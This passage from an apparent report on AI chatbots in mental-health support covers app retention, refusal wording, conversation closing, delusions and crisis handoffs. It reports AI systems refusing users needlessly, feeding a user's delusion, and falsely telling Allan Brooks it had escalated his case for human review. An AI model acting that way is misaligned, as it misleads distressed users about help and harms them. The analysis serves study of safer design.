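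*Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (Psychiatric News, 2025) summarises another meta-analysis, which covered 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety and measured use separately from missed questionnaires. It found that 92% of participants opened the app at least once and 62% did the minimum that the trial required. The 38% who fell short were twice the 19% who missed the assessment after the trial. The 62% figure may be too high, because only a quarter of the trials reported this measure, and trials with poor results may have been less likely to report it. Fewer people missed the assessment in trials that included some human contact.

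### How long people stay in ordinary use

Far fewer people keep using an app when they are not in a trial. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench et al., 2019) reports usage data for 93 popular Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional wellbeing. For the median app, 3.9% of the people who installed and opened it used it on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. The day 30 median was zero for breathing exercise apps and 8.9% for two apps in which users support each other.

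The 97% includes anyone who skipped day 30 but came back later, so the share who had left for good must have been somewhat lower. The data also date from 2017 and 2018, but the gap between these apps and the trials is too large for either point to explain.

Baumel and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. People who join a trial have made a commitment, have some contact with the research staff, and complete assessments, often for pay. Researchers also tend to recruit people who are more willing than most to persist with an app. A company that kept four out of five users in a trial will probably keep a smaller share outside it.

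A more recent study suggests that some people may keep using chatbots based on generative AI for much longer. For *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, McAlister (2026) analysed the records of 5,082 paying American users of the app Mental, which its maker markets mainly to men. Between October 2024 and March 2026, 30.6% had one session with its chatbot, 14.2% had two, and 25.0% had ten or more. Among those who came back, the average gap between sessions was about 13 days.

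Some of the single-session users had probably not left, because anyone who joined in the last few days of the study had little time to return. But the study also excluded about 10,000 American users who did not pay, and people who pay for an app are more likely to keep using it. The app's maker employed McAlister's company as its scientific team, although the company says its pay did not depend on the findings.

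In the study, 69.4% of users returned after their first session. This is a better measure of how many users leave than the study's higher figure, that users returned after 92.6% of sessions. The higher figure counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users dominate it. If one person has 100 sessions and nine people have one each, 99 of the 109 sessions (91%) are followed by another, even though nine of the ten people never come back.

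When people return to a chatbot, that does not necessarily mean it is helping them. Users came back for another session after about 88% of the sessions they had given the lowest possible rating. McAlister suggests that some people may return because they are distressed and have little other support, or because they rely on the chatbot too much.

None of these studies covers general-purpose assistants. Someone may stop discussing their grief with ChatGPT but keep using it for recipes, and the company's records would still show an active user. Ruth, who has talked to her assistant most nights for months, would be an unusually persistent user of any of these apps.

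### Why a planned last session may never happen

A therapist can plan a last session because the client has an appointment, but app users don't have appointments. Most users in these studies stopped early or came only now and then. A progress review at the tenth session would have reached at most a quarter of Mental's paying users, and a farewell conversation at the end of a three-month programme would have reached even fewer.

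The assistant should therefore give users what they need to manage without it early on. If it knows of a bereavement group that might suit Ruth, it should mention the group when the subject comes up, because there may be no later conversation. For the same reason, a coping technique that is useful after one conversation is better than one that depends on five more.

The company also cannot tell from someone's silence whether they have recovered, lost interest or become too depressed to write. A high dropout rate therefore doesn't show whether a service has failed or its users no longer need it. A company could learn more by occasionally asking current users whether the conversations help, though this would miss the people who had already left.

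Planned endings are still useful when the company sets the date. Kelly and colleagues recommend repeated reminders and conversations about what comes next in a service's last weeks. These would reach the people still using it, who are likely to include its most attached users, since less interested users will mostly have left. For the same reason, a company should not cite low average retention as evidence that a shutdown will hurt hardly anyone.

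### Did stopping Woebot bring symptoms back?

Kelly and colleagues' article on what happens when AI support stops makes a claim about Woebot, a scripted chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, that its cited source does not support. The article states that a trial found that stopping Woebot abruptly led to "a resurgence of depressive symptoms in some users", which would be direct evidence that withdrawing a chatbot can be followed by a relapse. The only source it cites is the original trial.

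*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety, and randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to read an ebook about depression. The students completed questionnaires at the start and two to three weeks later, when the average depression score was 11.1 out of 27 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the ebook group, a moderate difference in Woebot's favour.

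Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not assess the students a third time, after Woebot had stopped, so they could not detect a resurgence of symptoms. They state that they had no follow-up data to show whether the improvement lasted, and they recommend a longer study to collect it. They do not describe any student whose depression returned after they lost access.

The trial does show that people can quickly grow fond of a simple chatbot. After about two weeks, one student wrote, "I hope we can be friends forever". It is plausible that some students missed Woebot, but that doesn't mean they became depressed again.

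The mistake does not disprove the wider idea that losing a chatbot can harm people. Elsewhere in the article, Kelly and colleagues more carefully describe withdrawal-like distress as a hypothesised risk and warn that symptoms may return for several reasons, including an ordinary relapse or a treatment whose benefits don't last. The second possibility is realistic, since the meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials that Suhas BN and colleagues cite found no substantial benefit after three months.

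### What a withdrawal experiment would have to show

The most direct way to test whether losing a chatbot harms people would be to take it away from some regular users at random and let the others keep it. Kelly and colleagues call for trials of gradual endings but describe no experiment of this kind. In the Woebot trial, participants were randomly assigned to receive the chatbot or not, rather than to keep or lose it. The same is true of any trial that simply compares a chatbot with a waiting list.

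Such an experiment would also need a group that had never used the chatbot. For example, users might start with an average depression score of 14, which falls to 11 while they have the chatbot. If their score returns to 14 after the withdrawal, and people who never had the chatbot are also at 14, the users have lost a benefit but are no worse off than if they had never started. If their score rises to 17 while the other group is at 14, the withdrawal has probably done harm. Someone who measured only the users who lost access would see a "resurgence" in both cases. The first result is a reason to keep the service running, while the second might be a reason not to offer it without a plan for ending it.

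Existing crossover trials come close to this design. Each group receives both conditions in turn, so people who start with the chatbot usually lose it halfway through, on a date set by the researchers. Jabir and colleagues included four crossover trials but used only the data from before the switch because they were studying dropout. The later data might show what happened to people's symptoms once the chatbot was gone. But these participants knew from the start that their access was temporary, so they might take the loss better than someone whose companion disappears without warning.

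Researchers could also follow people after an ordinary trial ends. Bell, Linardon and colleagues (2026), in *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, identified 81 self-guided apps tested in controlled trials and could confirm that only 42 were publicly available. The unavailable apps had worked about as well as the available ones. Some participants must have lost an app that was helping them when the study closed, and a questionnaire a month or two later would show how they were doing.

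It would be hard to justify taking a chatbot away from people who depend on it just to see whether they suffer. A more acceptable experiment would use a service that is closing anyway. The company could give all users the same minimum notice and randomly offer half of them extra preparation, such as a gradual reduction or a closing conversation. It could then compare the two groups' symptoms a month before the closure and one and three months after it. This would show whether the extra preparation helped, but not how much harm the closure did, because everyone would lose the service.

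## Refusing a request or closing a conversation with a distressed user

A refusal comes in the middle of a conversation, sometimes just after the user has written something painful, without the weeks of notice a company can give before closing a service.

### What triggers a refusal

Many refusals happen because the developer trained the model to decline certain kinds of request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to judge a message by what came before it. A nursing student might ordinarily ask how strong a medicine is, but the same question is worrying from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they could not go on. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of such a request and answer the rest cautiously.

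The earlier warning sign may also come from a different conversation. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of serious risk, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and does not use for personalisation. Someone who mentioned suicide on Monday might find ChatGPT more guarded on Wednesday without knowing why. In OpenAI's tests of risk that builds up across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but OpenAI does not give the starting rate. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which could cause needless refusals.

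A company can also run a classifier, a separate program that checks messages and blocks some of them. When it blocks one, the user may see an error or a standard notice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests each, and a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests. Training a model to refuse more kindly would not help in these cases, because the user never sees the model's reply.

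The company can also route a sensitive exchange to a different model, as OpenAI sometimes does. The user still gets an answer, but the tone may change from one message to the next.

Finally, the instruction may come from an operator, a business that builds its product on another company's model. The operator's hidden instructions to the model, called a system prompt, can rule out whole subjects. If Ruth told her bank's assistant that she could not face closing her husband's account, it might reply that it can only discuss banking, even though the model could have said something kind.

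Any of these causes could produce the reply "I can't help with that," and the user usually can't tell which one did. Who can fix the problem depends on the cause, since a developer can retrain a model but only the operator can change the operator's instructions.

### How models word a refusal

Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals included an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and 23% included no reason. The stated reason was the company's rules in 6% of refusals and the model's inability to do what the user asked in 1%. The ethical category includes telling someone that an act could hurt them, so these refusals weren't necessarily lectures.

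A better measure of judgemental wording is how often the model presented the request itself as wrong. It did so in about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, though these were also the most sympathetic refusals in the study. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, partly because people who think about harming themselves may already feel ashamed. Some of these judgements may have been fairly mild, since a refusal counted if it only called an act harmful.

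OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A stock "I'm sorry, but" was perhaps never worth much, though other expressions of warmth have not consistently replaced it. The study behind these figures looked only at the wording of refusals and did not ask users how they felt about them. Its requests came from collections of harmful prompts, so few resemble what a grieving person would write.

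### How often models push back

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations that Anthropic studied in 2025, usually to protect the user. In coaching conversations, a common reason was a request for dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling, Claude often pushed back when people said they intended to harm themselves, or when they asked for a diagnosis or professional therapy.

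Refusals can affect many regular users even when few conversations contain one. If 2% of supportive conversations contained a refusal, and refusals occurred at random, someone who had one supportive conversation every night would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one refusal in a month.

Too little pushback could also be a problem. Anthropic was concerned that people might get used to "endless empathy", which friends and partners rarely provide. Some pushback, such as questioning Ruth's belief that the quarrel hastened her husband's death, is part of good support, so fewer refusals may not always be better.

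Models rarely turn away someone who simply says they are suicidal. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts, and in 99.7% of them the first reply recommended outside help. When the user declined, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies. The exceptions were the three that repeated the recommendation longest.

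This suggests that current models seldom end such a conversation abruptly on their own. But Nepal and colleagues accessed the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that a company may add to its app. A classifier in the app could still interrupt a conversation that the model would have continued.

### What users and clinicians told Tang and colleagues

The most detailed account of how users experience refusals comes from Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025, they surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed six of these users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users said a model had refused them when they were seeking support.

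All participants rated written scenarios, so many were judging an experience they had never had. Tang and colleagues wrote seven scenarios based on 11 news articles and 7 social media posts. They acknowledge that such reports are mostly negative, because people rarely post about a refusal that went well.

Participants rated each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Counting each person once, this difference of 0.43 points has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain it. Ratings also varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of nearly two points among users, so people evidently disagreed about whether these refusals helped or hurt.

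Participants in both groups expected the effects to improve with time. The average was 3.49 for the first minutes and hours after a refusal, and 4.07 for the days, weeks or months after that. Nobody tracked users over the longer period, so the second figure is mostly a prediction. It does fit the account of one man who said in his interview that he had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

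From the interviews, Tang and colleagues divided the experience of a refusal into five phases.

What users expect from an assistant can affect how they react when it refuses. One man had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and heard similar stories from people he knew. When ChatGPT declined a subject, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". Users and professionals both wanted assistants to explain their limits early. One professional compared this to telling new patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves.

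The refusal itself often seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. A man over 65 mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the model replied that it could not give medical advice. He had only been talking about getting older, and he began to wonder who might use what he had written. A woman who was thinking about a prayer got a reply from what she took to be a "safety model", saying that it could not break curses for her. Users suggested that the model ask what they mean before refusing. The professionals would do the same. One described how clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, by asking about plans, intent and access to means.

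In the third phase, the user reacts to the wording. One woman felt ashamed when a message implied that she had brought up something inappropriate. She still preferred blunt refusals to soft ones that change the subject, because she could at least recognise a blunt refusal. She said the soft ones were "camouflaged" among paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation.

She liked one message from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it blamed the system rather than her. But the message is untrue if the company has decided to prohibit the topic. Saying "I'm not able to discuss this here, and it isn't because of anything you did" would spare her the shame without misleading her.

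The fourth phase is the referral that often accompanies a refusal. Many users found generic advice to seek help dismissive, while professionals generally considered it the safest choice. One professional admitted that a bare crisis number could feel to users like "the AI is hanging up on them".

Some users accepted the refusal and others looked for help elsewhere. One turned to Gemini when ChatGPT refused. Another understood that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A professional said that her clients may also be upset when she has to act on a suicide risk, but she can usually work to regain their trust at later sessions. An assistant that never mentions the refusal again does not try to regain the user's trust.

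Tang and colleagues conclude that companies should not judge a refusal separately from the rest of the product. A refusal is likely to hurt more if the assistant has spent months sounding like a close friend. The conclusion is reasonable, and it means better wording alone would not solve the problem for a companion app. But it rests on interviews with six users who volunteered, which is not enough to establish how common any of these reactions is.

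### Harm from an abrupt refusal

Ni and Yang attribute the harm of an abrupt refusal to the sudden switch from an attentive listener to an impersonal notice. Because users get no explanation for the switch, they may be confused as well as hurt.

The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test. People who trigger a safety refusal are often already in distress, so they would probably do worse than other users even if every refusal were kind. Ni and Yang recognise that researchers would have to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the distress that led to the refusal.

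They propose a staged alternative called the Compassionate Completion Standard. It has ten steps, which can be condensed as follows:

1. Before any crisis, explain that safety rules limit some topics.
2. When a risk appears, slow the conversation down and acknowledge the feeling.
3. Explain the rule in plain language.
4. Offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline.
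5. Make clear that the limit comes from the system's design and is not the user's fault.
6. Agree on a next step, check that it suits the user, and say how they can resume the conversation.

Some of their sample wording is good, such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you", which would have addressed the shame that Tang and colleagues' interviewee described. Other lines are less successful. One invites the user to take a step "within what's safe for both of us", which suggests that the chatbot is also in danger. Ten steps may also be too many for someone in crisis, who might read only the first two sentences.

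Nobody appears to have tested the standard or randomly assigned distressed people to an abrupt or a gentler refusal. The closest later experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used factual questions and showed 599 people 18 replies each. For some participants, a few or many of the replies were refusals, either with a brief reason, such as conflicting information, or without one.

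In the experiment, giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were rare. People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. If this carries over to emotional conversations, an explanation would help Ruth accept an occasional refusal, but not an assistant that refuses every other night. It may not carry over, because little was at stake for the participants and the reasons had nothing to do with their safety. The preference for false answers is also a reason not to use satisfaction as the only measure, since a distressed user might prefer a dangerous answer to none.

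A company could test Ni and Yang's idea without withholding anything from anyone. When its model was already going to refuse a request, the company could randomly choose between two safe wordings of the refusal. The next day, it could ask consenting users how they felt and whether they had talked to anybody.

### The same message, answered in two ways

Suppose Ruth has hardly slept for three nights. At two in the morning, she writes that her husband's sleeping tablets are still in the bathroom. She asks how many she can take, because she just doesn't want to be awake any more. She may only want to sleep, but she may also be thinking of suicide.

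An abrupt reply would be, "I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, call or text 988." This withholds a dangerous answer, which matters most, but the assistant hasn't explained what was wrong with her question or asked whether she is suicidal. If she writes again and gets the same reply, she may end the conversation with the tablets still within reach.

A gentler reply might be: "I won't suggest a number, because his doctor chose those tablets for him and they could be dangerous for you. You haven't done anything wrong by asking. When you say you don't want to be awake, do you mean you're desperate for sleep, or are you thinking about ending your life?"

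This reply refuses just as firmly, but it limits the refusal to the tablets and gives a true reason that Ruth can understand. It also asks directly about suicide, as a clinician would, and her answer determines what the assistant should say next.

If Ruth says she only wants to sleep, the assistant can suggest that she leave her husband's tablets alone and ask a pharmacist what is safe for her. It can then talk with her about the night, or about her husband. If she says she is thinking of ending her life, or avoids the question, it should give her the crisis number, ask her to move the tablets out of reach, and encourage her to wake her sister. It should keep talking to her while she does this. A cautious company might also include the crisis number in the first reply, which would make that reply one sentence longer.

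### Risks of the gentler reply

If the assistant stays in the conversation after refusing a request, the user has more chances to get what it refused. Ruth could ask again in different words, or say that her doctor has approved the tablets. Nepal and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots may fail to maintain safety limits in long conversations. Ni and Yang want trials to check whether their method prolongs high-risk exchanges. The assistant therefore has to repeat the refusal each time the user asks again, however friendly the conversation has become. OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations, so training can evidently help.

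A model that continues the conversation may also start to present itself as the person's main support. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were the most likely to do this (a strong correlation, −0.80). When a scripted user declined a crisis line and said they would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety. But no company can guarantee that a model will remain available, and the sentence gives the user a reason not to call anyone else. "I can keep talking while you decide whom to call" would be as warm and more accurate.

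A longer conversation also gives the assistant more chances to give bad advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted emotional conversations, which an automated judge scored out of 10. On average, the later GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower at avoiding harmful or unqualified advice (9.28 versus 9.70). In a conversation about panic attacks, its advice score was 7.64, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

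Crisis detection sometimes improved much more. When a scripted minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. For someone at risk of suicide, the model that detects crises better is the better choice. Ruth could still be worse off with it if it recognised her distress and then recommended a medicine instead of referring her to a pharmacist. All three models are now old, so the scores illustrate the trade-off better than they describe current assistants.

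Sympathetic phrasing can also make an assistant sound like a therapist. Ni and Yang's suggested question about a safety rule, "How does that feel to hear?", has this effect, and so does their closing praise for the "thoughtful steps" the user has made. The reply to Ruth avoids this by using words a sensible neighbour might use.

These risks are good reasons to keep the gentler reply short and consistent, but they do not justify the abrupt reply, which leaves a possibly suicidal person alone before the assistant has found out how much danger they are in.

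### When the model closes the chat

Users can normally send another message after a refusal. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to close a conversation, which prevents the user from sending more messages in it (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The models may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to.

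The user can't add messages to a closed conversation but can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't have to lose a long conversation. Other chats on the account are unaffected. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature.

The main purpose of Anthropic's conversation-ending feature was to protect the model. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and treats the feature as an easy precaution in case they do. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors or information that would enable large-scale violence. In simulations where it could end such conversations, it tended to do so. These cases have little in common with an emotional conversation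 that has become too difficult.

Anthropic tells Claude not to close a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This is the right rule, but it depends on Claude recognising the risk. A man might insult Claude for an hour without mentioning that he plans to kill himself that night. Kelly and colleagues suggest that hostility may be a sign of distress, which gives Claude a reason to ask about his safety before closing the chat. The rule also doesn't clearly protect someone who is in despair but in no immediate danger.

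Closing chats has since also become a way to enforce a rule on users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced changes to address abusive behaviour towards its models, and the new policy took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the ban as covering "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban applies only to extreme cases of users being repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It exempts common forms of frustration and pushback, dark creative themes and model testing.

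According to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026), the main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that Claude may also end extreme conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

If Ruth swore at Claude on the anniversary of her husband's death, the exemption for ordinary frustration should cover her. A harder case is a lonely man who abuses Claude every night because he has nobody else to be angry with. His abuse is sustained, but it arguably has a purpose, and Claude would have to decide whether that purpose is discernible. If Claude closes the chat, he should be told that the abuse was the reason and that he can come back. Otherwise, he may conclude that Claude rejected him for being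 unhappy.

### Conversations that feed a delusion

The argument for closing a chat is stronger when the conversation itself is making someone ill. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if it has agreed for three hundred messages that a man's neighbours are sending him coded signals, it is likely to agree again. A new chat would start without those messages, and the interruption might give him a chance to sleep. Companies, like therapists, have a duty to stop doing harm, and that duty clearly applies here.

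However, a model that can detect that it is reinforcing a delusion can usually stop agreeing without closing the conversation. It could tell the man that it doesn't think the noises are signals, and ask whether he has slept and whether he feels safe. It needs to close the conversation only if it keeps slipping back into agreement. A model that keeps doing this can't reliably assess its own replies, so the company needs a separate system to check them.

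Closing the chat could also do serious harm. The man may be terrified, or thinking of suicide, without having said so. He might also fit the closure into the delusion and decide that somebody silenced the assistant because he was close to the truth. Closing the chat may not stop the harmful exchange either, because he can open another one in seconds or switch to another company's model. If the assistant's memory is on, its notes about the neighbours may carry over to a new chat with it.

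There is little evidence to settle the matter. Anthropic left delusions out of its 2025 study of supportive conversations, and its account of the conversation-closing feature does not mention them. OpenAI's safety summaries could in principle carry a warning from one chat into the next, but when the company described them in May 2026, they covered only self-harm and harm to others.

Until somebody tests the alternatives, the safest approach is for the model to stop endorsing the belief but keep talking. If it starts endorsing the belief again, the company could end that conversation and immediately open a new one. The new chat would need a short factual note about the risk, so that the model doesn't begin by agreeing again, and the man would need an honest explanation, such as "I was agreeing with things I had no evidence for, so I've started a new conversation." If there is any sign that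 he may be in danger, the model should begin the new chat by asking about his safety, with a crisis number already on the screen.

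## Handing a user over to human help

When someone needs more than an assistant can give, the assistant can pass them to a person who can help. Suppose Ruth writes that she no longer sees the point of getting up. A complete handoff takes five steps. The assistant has to notice that she may be in danger, choose who could help her, and offer that help in a way she might accept. Someone then has to make contact, and someone should check later that she got through.

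Chatbots usually stop after making the offer. The handoff is then cold, because Ruth has to ring the number herself and nobody finds out whether she did.

### Noticing the need

Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk, according to research by the AI lab Transluce described in Axios' *Study* (2026). The Seattle company Mpathic tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. Its suicide tests used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled with risks that were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

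This weakness matters most for regular users, who may never write a single alarming sentence. Over three weeks Ruth might mention, in separate messages, that she has stopped cooking, given away her husband's tools and put off a visit from her sister, and each message would look ordinary for a widow.

### What the study behind the TIME story found

Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The underlying study, by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, supports a milder version of this claim.

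For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, an AI model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should do, and a clinician revised it heavily. *DistressBench* tested 25 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on every conversation three times. A panel of three AI judges marked the replies and agreed with clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other.

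The median model satisfied 71.4% of the checklist, with items weighted by importance. The median was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% for giving practical resources and 46.0% for calming the situation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest overall score, 88.4%. Its typical reply was 747 words long, more than twice the usual length, and someone in a crisis may not read that much. Longer replies tended to score higher, and when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell to seventh place.

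TIME found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its last reply missed at least one resource step on the clinician's checklist. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Most of the conversations that missed a step still included a referral. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of them and found that the model encouraged the user to contact some human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0%. The model usually failed by giving generic advice where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step. The other 5.5% contained no referral. If every conversation that passed the resource items included one, then models recognised a crisis but referred the user to nobody in about 2% of cases (5.5% of 35.3%).

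The scoring rule also made the models look somewhat worse, because the judges marked only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had made a referral earlier and not repeated it. A user who was given a phone number two messages earlier still has it, though some clinicians might think the model should have repeated it.

Models seem able to do better. In a follow-up test, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own replies next to ones that met a criterion they had missed. When told the criterion, the models nearly always identified the reply that met it, but without it they usually preferred their own. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations included an explicit defence of leaving it out. Developers could presumably train models to include such items, but it is unclear from the study whether the clinicians or the models had the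 better judgement. Its scores were only weakly related to whether clinicians would have sent the reply.

In tests by Rein and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a completely blank reply in 7.5% of its attempts. A blank reply is worse than a cold handoff because it doesn't even give the user a number to call. Blank replies occurred in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The cause was apparently a filter that reacted more to hostile language than to danger. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to reach the model ran the filter, and people who use Claude's own app may never encounter it. The rate for the later Fable 5.1 was 1.7%.

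### Helpline banners

ChatGPT refers suicidal users to the 988 crisis line in the US, to Samaritans in the UK, and to an international directory in most other places, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI admits in the same post that ChatGPT might give a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

On Claude's website, Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for their country. The organisation ThroughLine supplies the list of resources, which covers more than 170 countries. The banner doesn't depend on the wording of the model's reply, so it can appear even if the reply doesn't mention a helpline.

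Anthropic also tests whether Claude handles such conversations well, including by offering resources without being overbearing. In conversations of several messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Both models are now out of date, and the test measured Claude's replies rather than whether anyone got help.

A banner lets the user reach a helpline without looking up a number. It is still a cold handoff, because if Ruth closes it, no one will know that she needed help.

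### Trusted contacts and human review

OpenAI has gone further with an optional feature for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
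3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no quotations from the chat.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts.

This is close to a warm handoff, because a person who knows the user hears about the danger without the user having to call anyone. Warning the user is also sensible, since it lets them tell the contact in their own words. The last step is the weakest, because OpenAI describes no way of finding out whether the contact saw the message or went to see the user. An hour is also a long time for someone who is about to act, so ChatGPT still has to recommend emergency services.

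Human review on this scale is possible because few users enrol and few cases are serious enough to need review. Roughly 1.2 million people a week have chats that may show signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each person would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time staff. That would be expensive but possible for a company of OpenAI's size. It is less clear whether users would accept strangers reading so many of their most private conversations.

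### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. Her parents learned of this only after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations.

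ChatGPT detected the danger and recommended the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it, and no one was told. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk.

Rottenberg already had such a person, a human therapist, who did not know that she was suicidal. The therapist knew her, as a crisis line would not have, and could have assessed the risk. ChatGPT could have asked whether she had told the therapist and, if not, helped her write two sentences to send before the next appointment. This would not have required an alert or a breach of privacy.

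Nobody can know whether she would have sent the message. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, but it may have been the only listener her daughter would ever have told. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell which is true. Trusted Contact did not exist at the time, and her daughter might not have nominated anybody even if it had, because she was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her.

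### Allan Brooks

In the second case, the chatbot invented a handoff. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

When Brooks realised after almost a month that none of it was true, he wanted OpenAI to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. He asked whether that was true, and it insisted that it had flagged the conversation itself, in addition to an automatic flag. A few hours later it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

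All of this was false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether the company's systems had flagged anything, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots' mistakes, and a third attempt was no more successful.

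A false claim of this kind can do more harm than giving only a telephone number, because a user who believes help is on its way may stop looking for it, while one with just a number knows they still have to ring. Brooks happened to be suspicious, but Adler mentions another distressed user, later killed by police, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of what the product can do, and regularly testing whether it describes itself honestly. The list has become more important since OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, because what the product can do now varies between users. If Ruth has not enrolled, an honest reply would be, "I can't contact anyone for you, and I can't see whether anyone will read this. If you'd like your sister to know, I can help you write to her now." If she has enrolled, the same reply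 would mislead her, since her sister might get an alert.

### Do people use the number they are given?

The best evidence on referrals by software predates ChatGPT. It comes from Koko, a peer support app where users replied to each other's posts about their problems. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested the app's attempts to persuade people in a crisis to use the services it listed.

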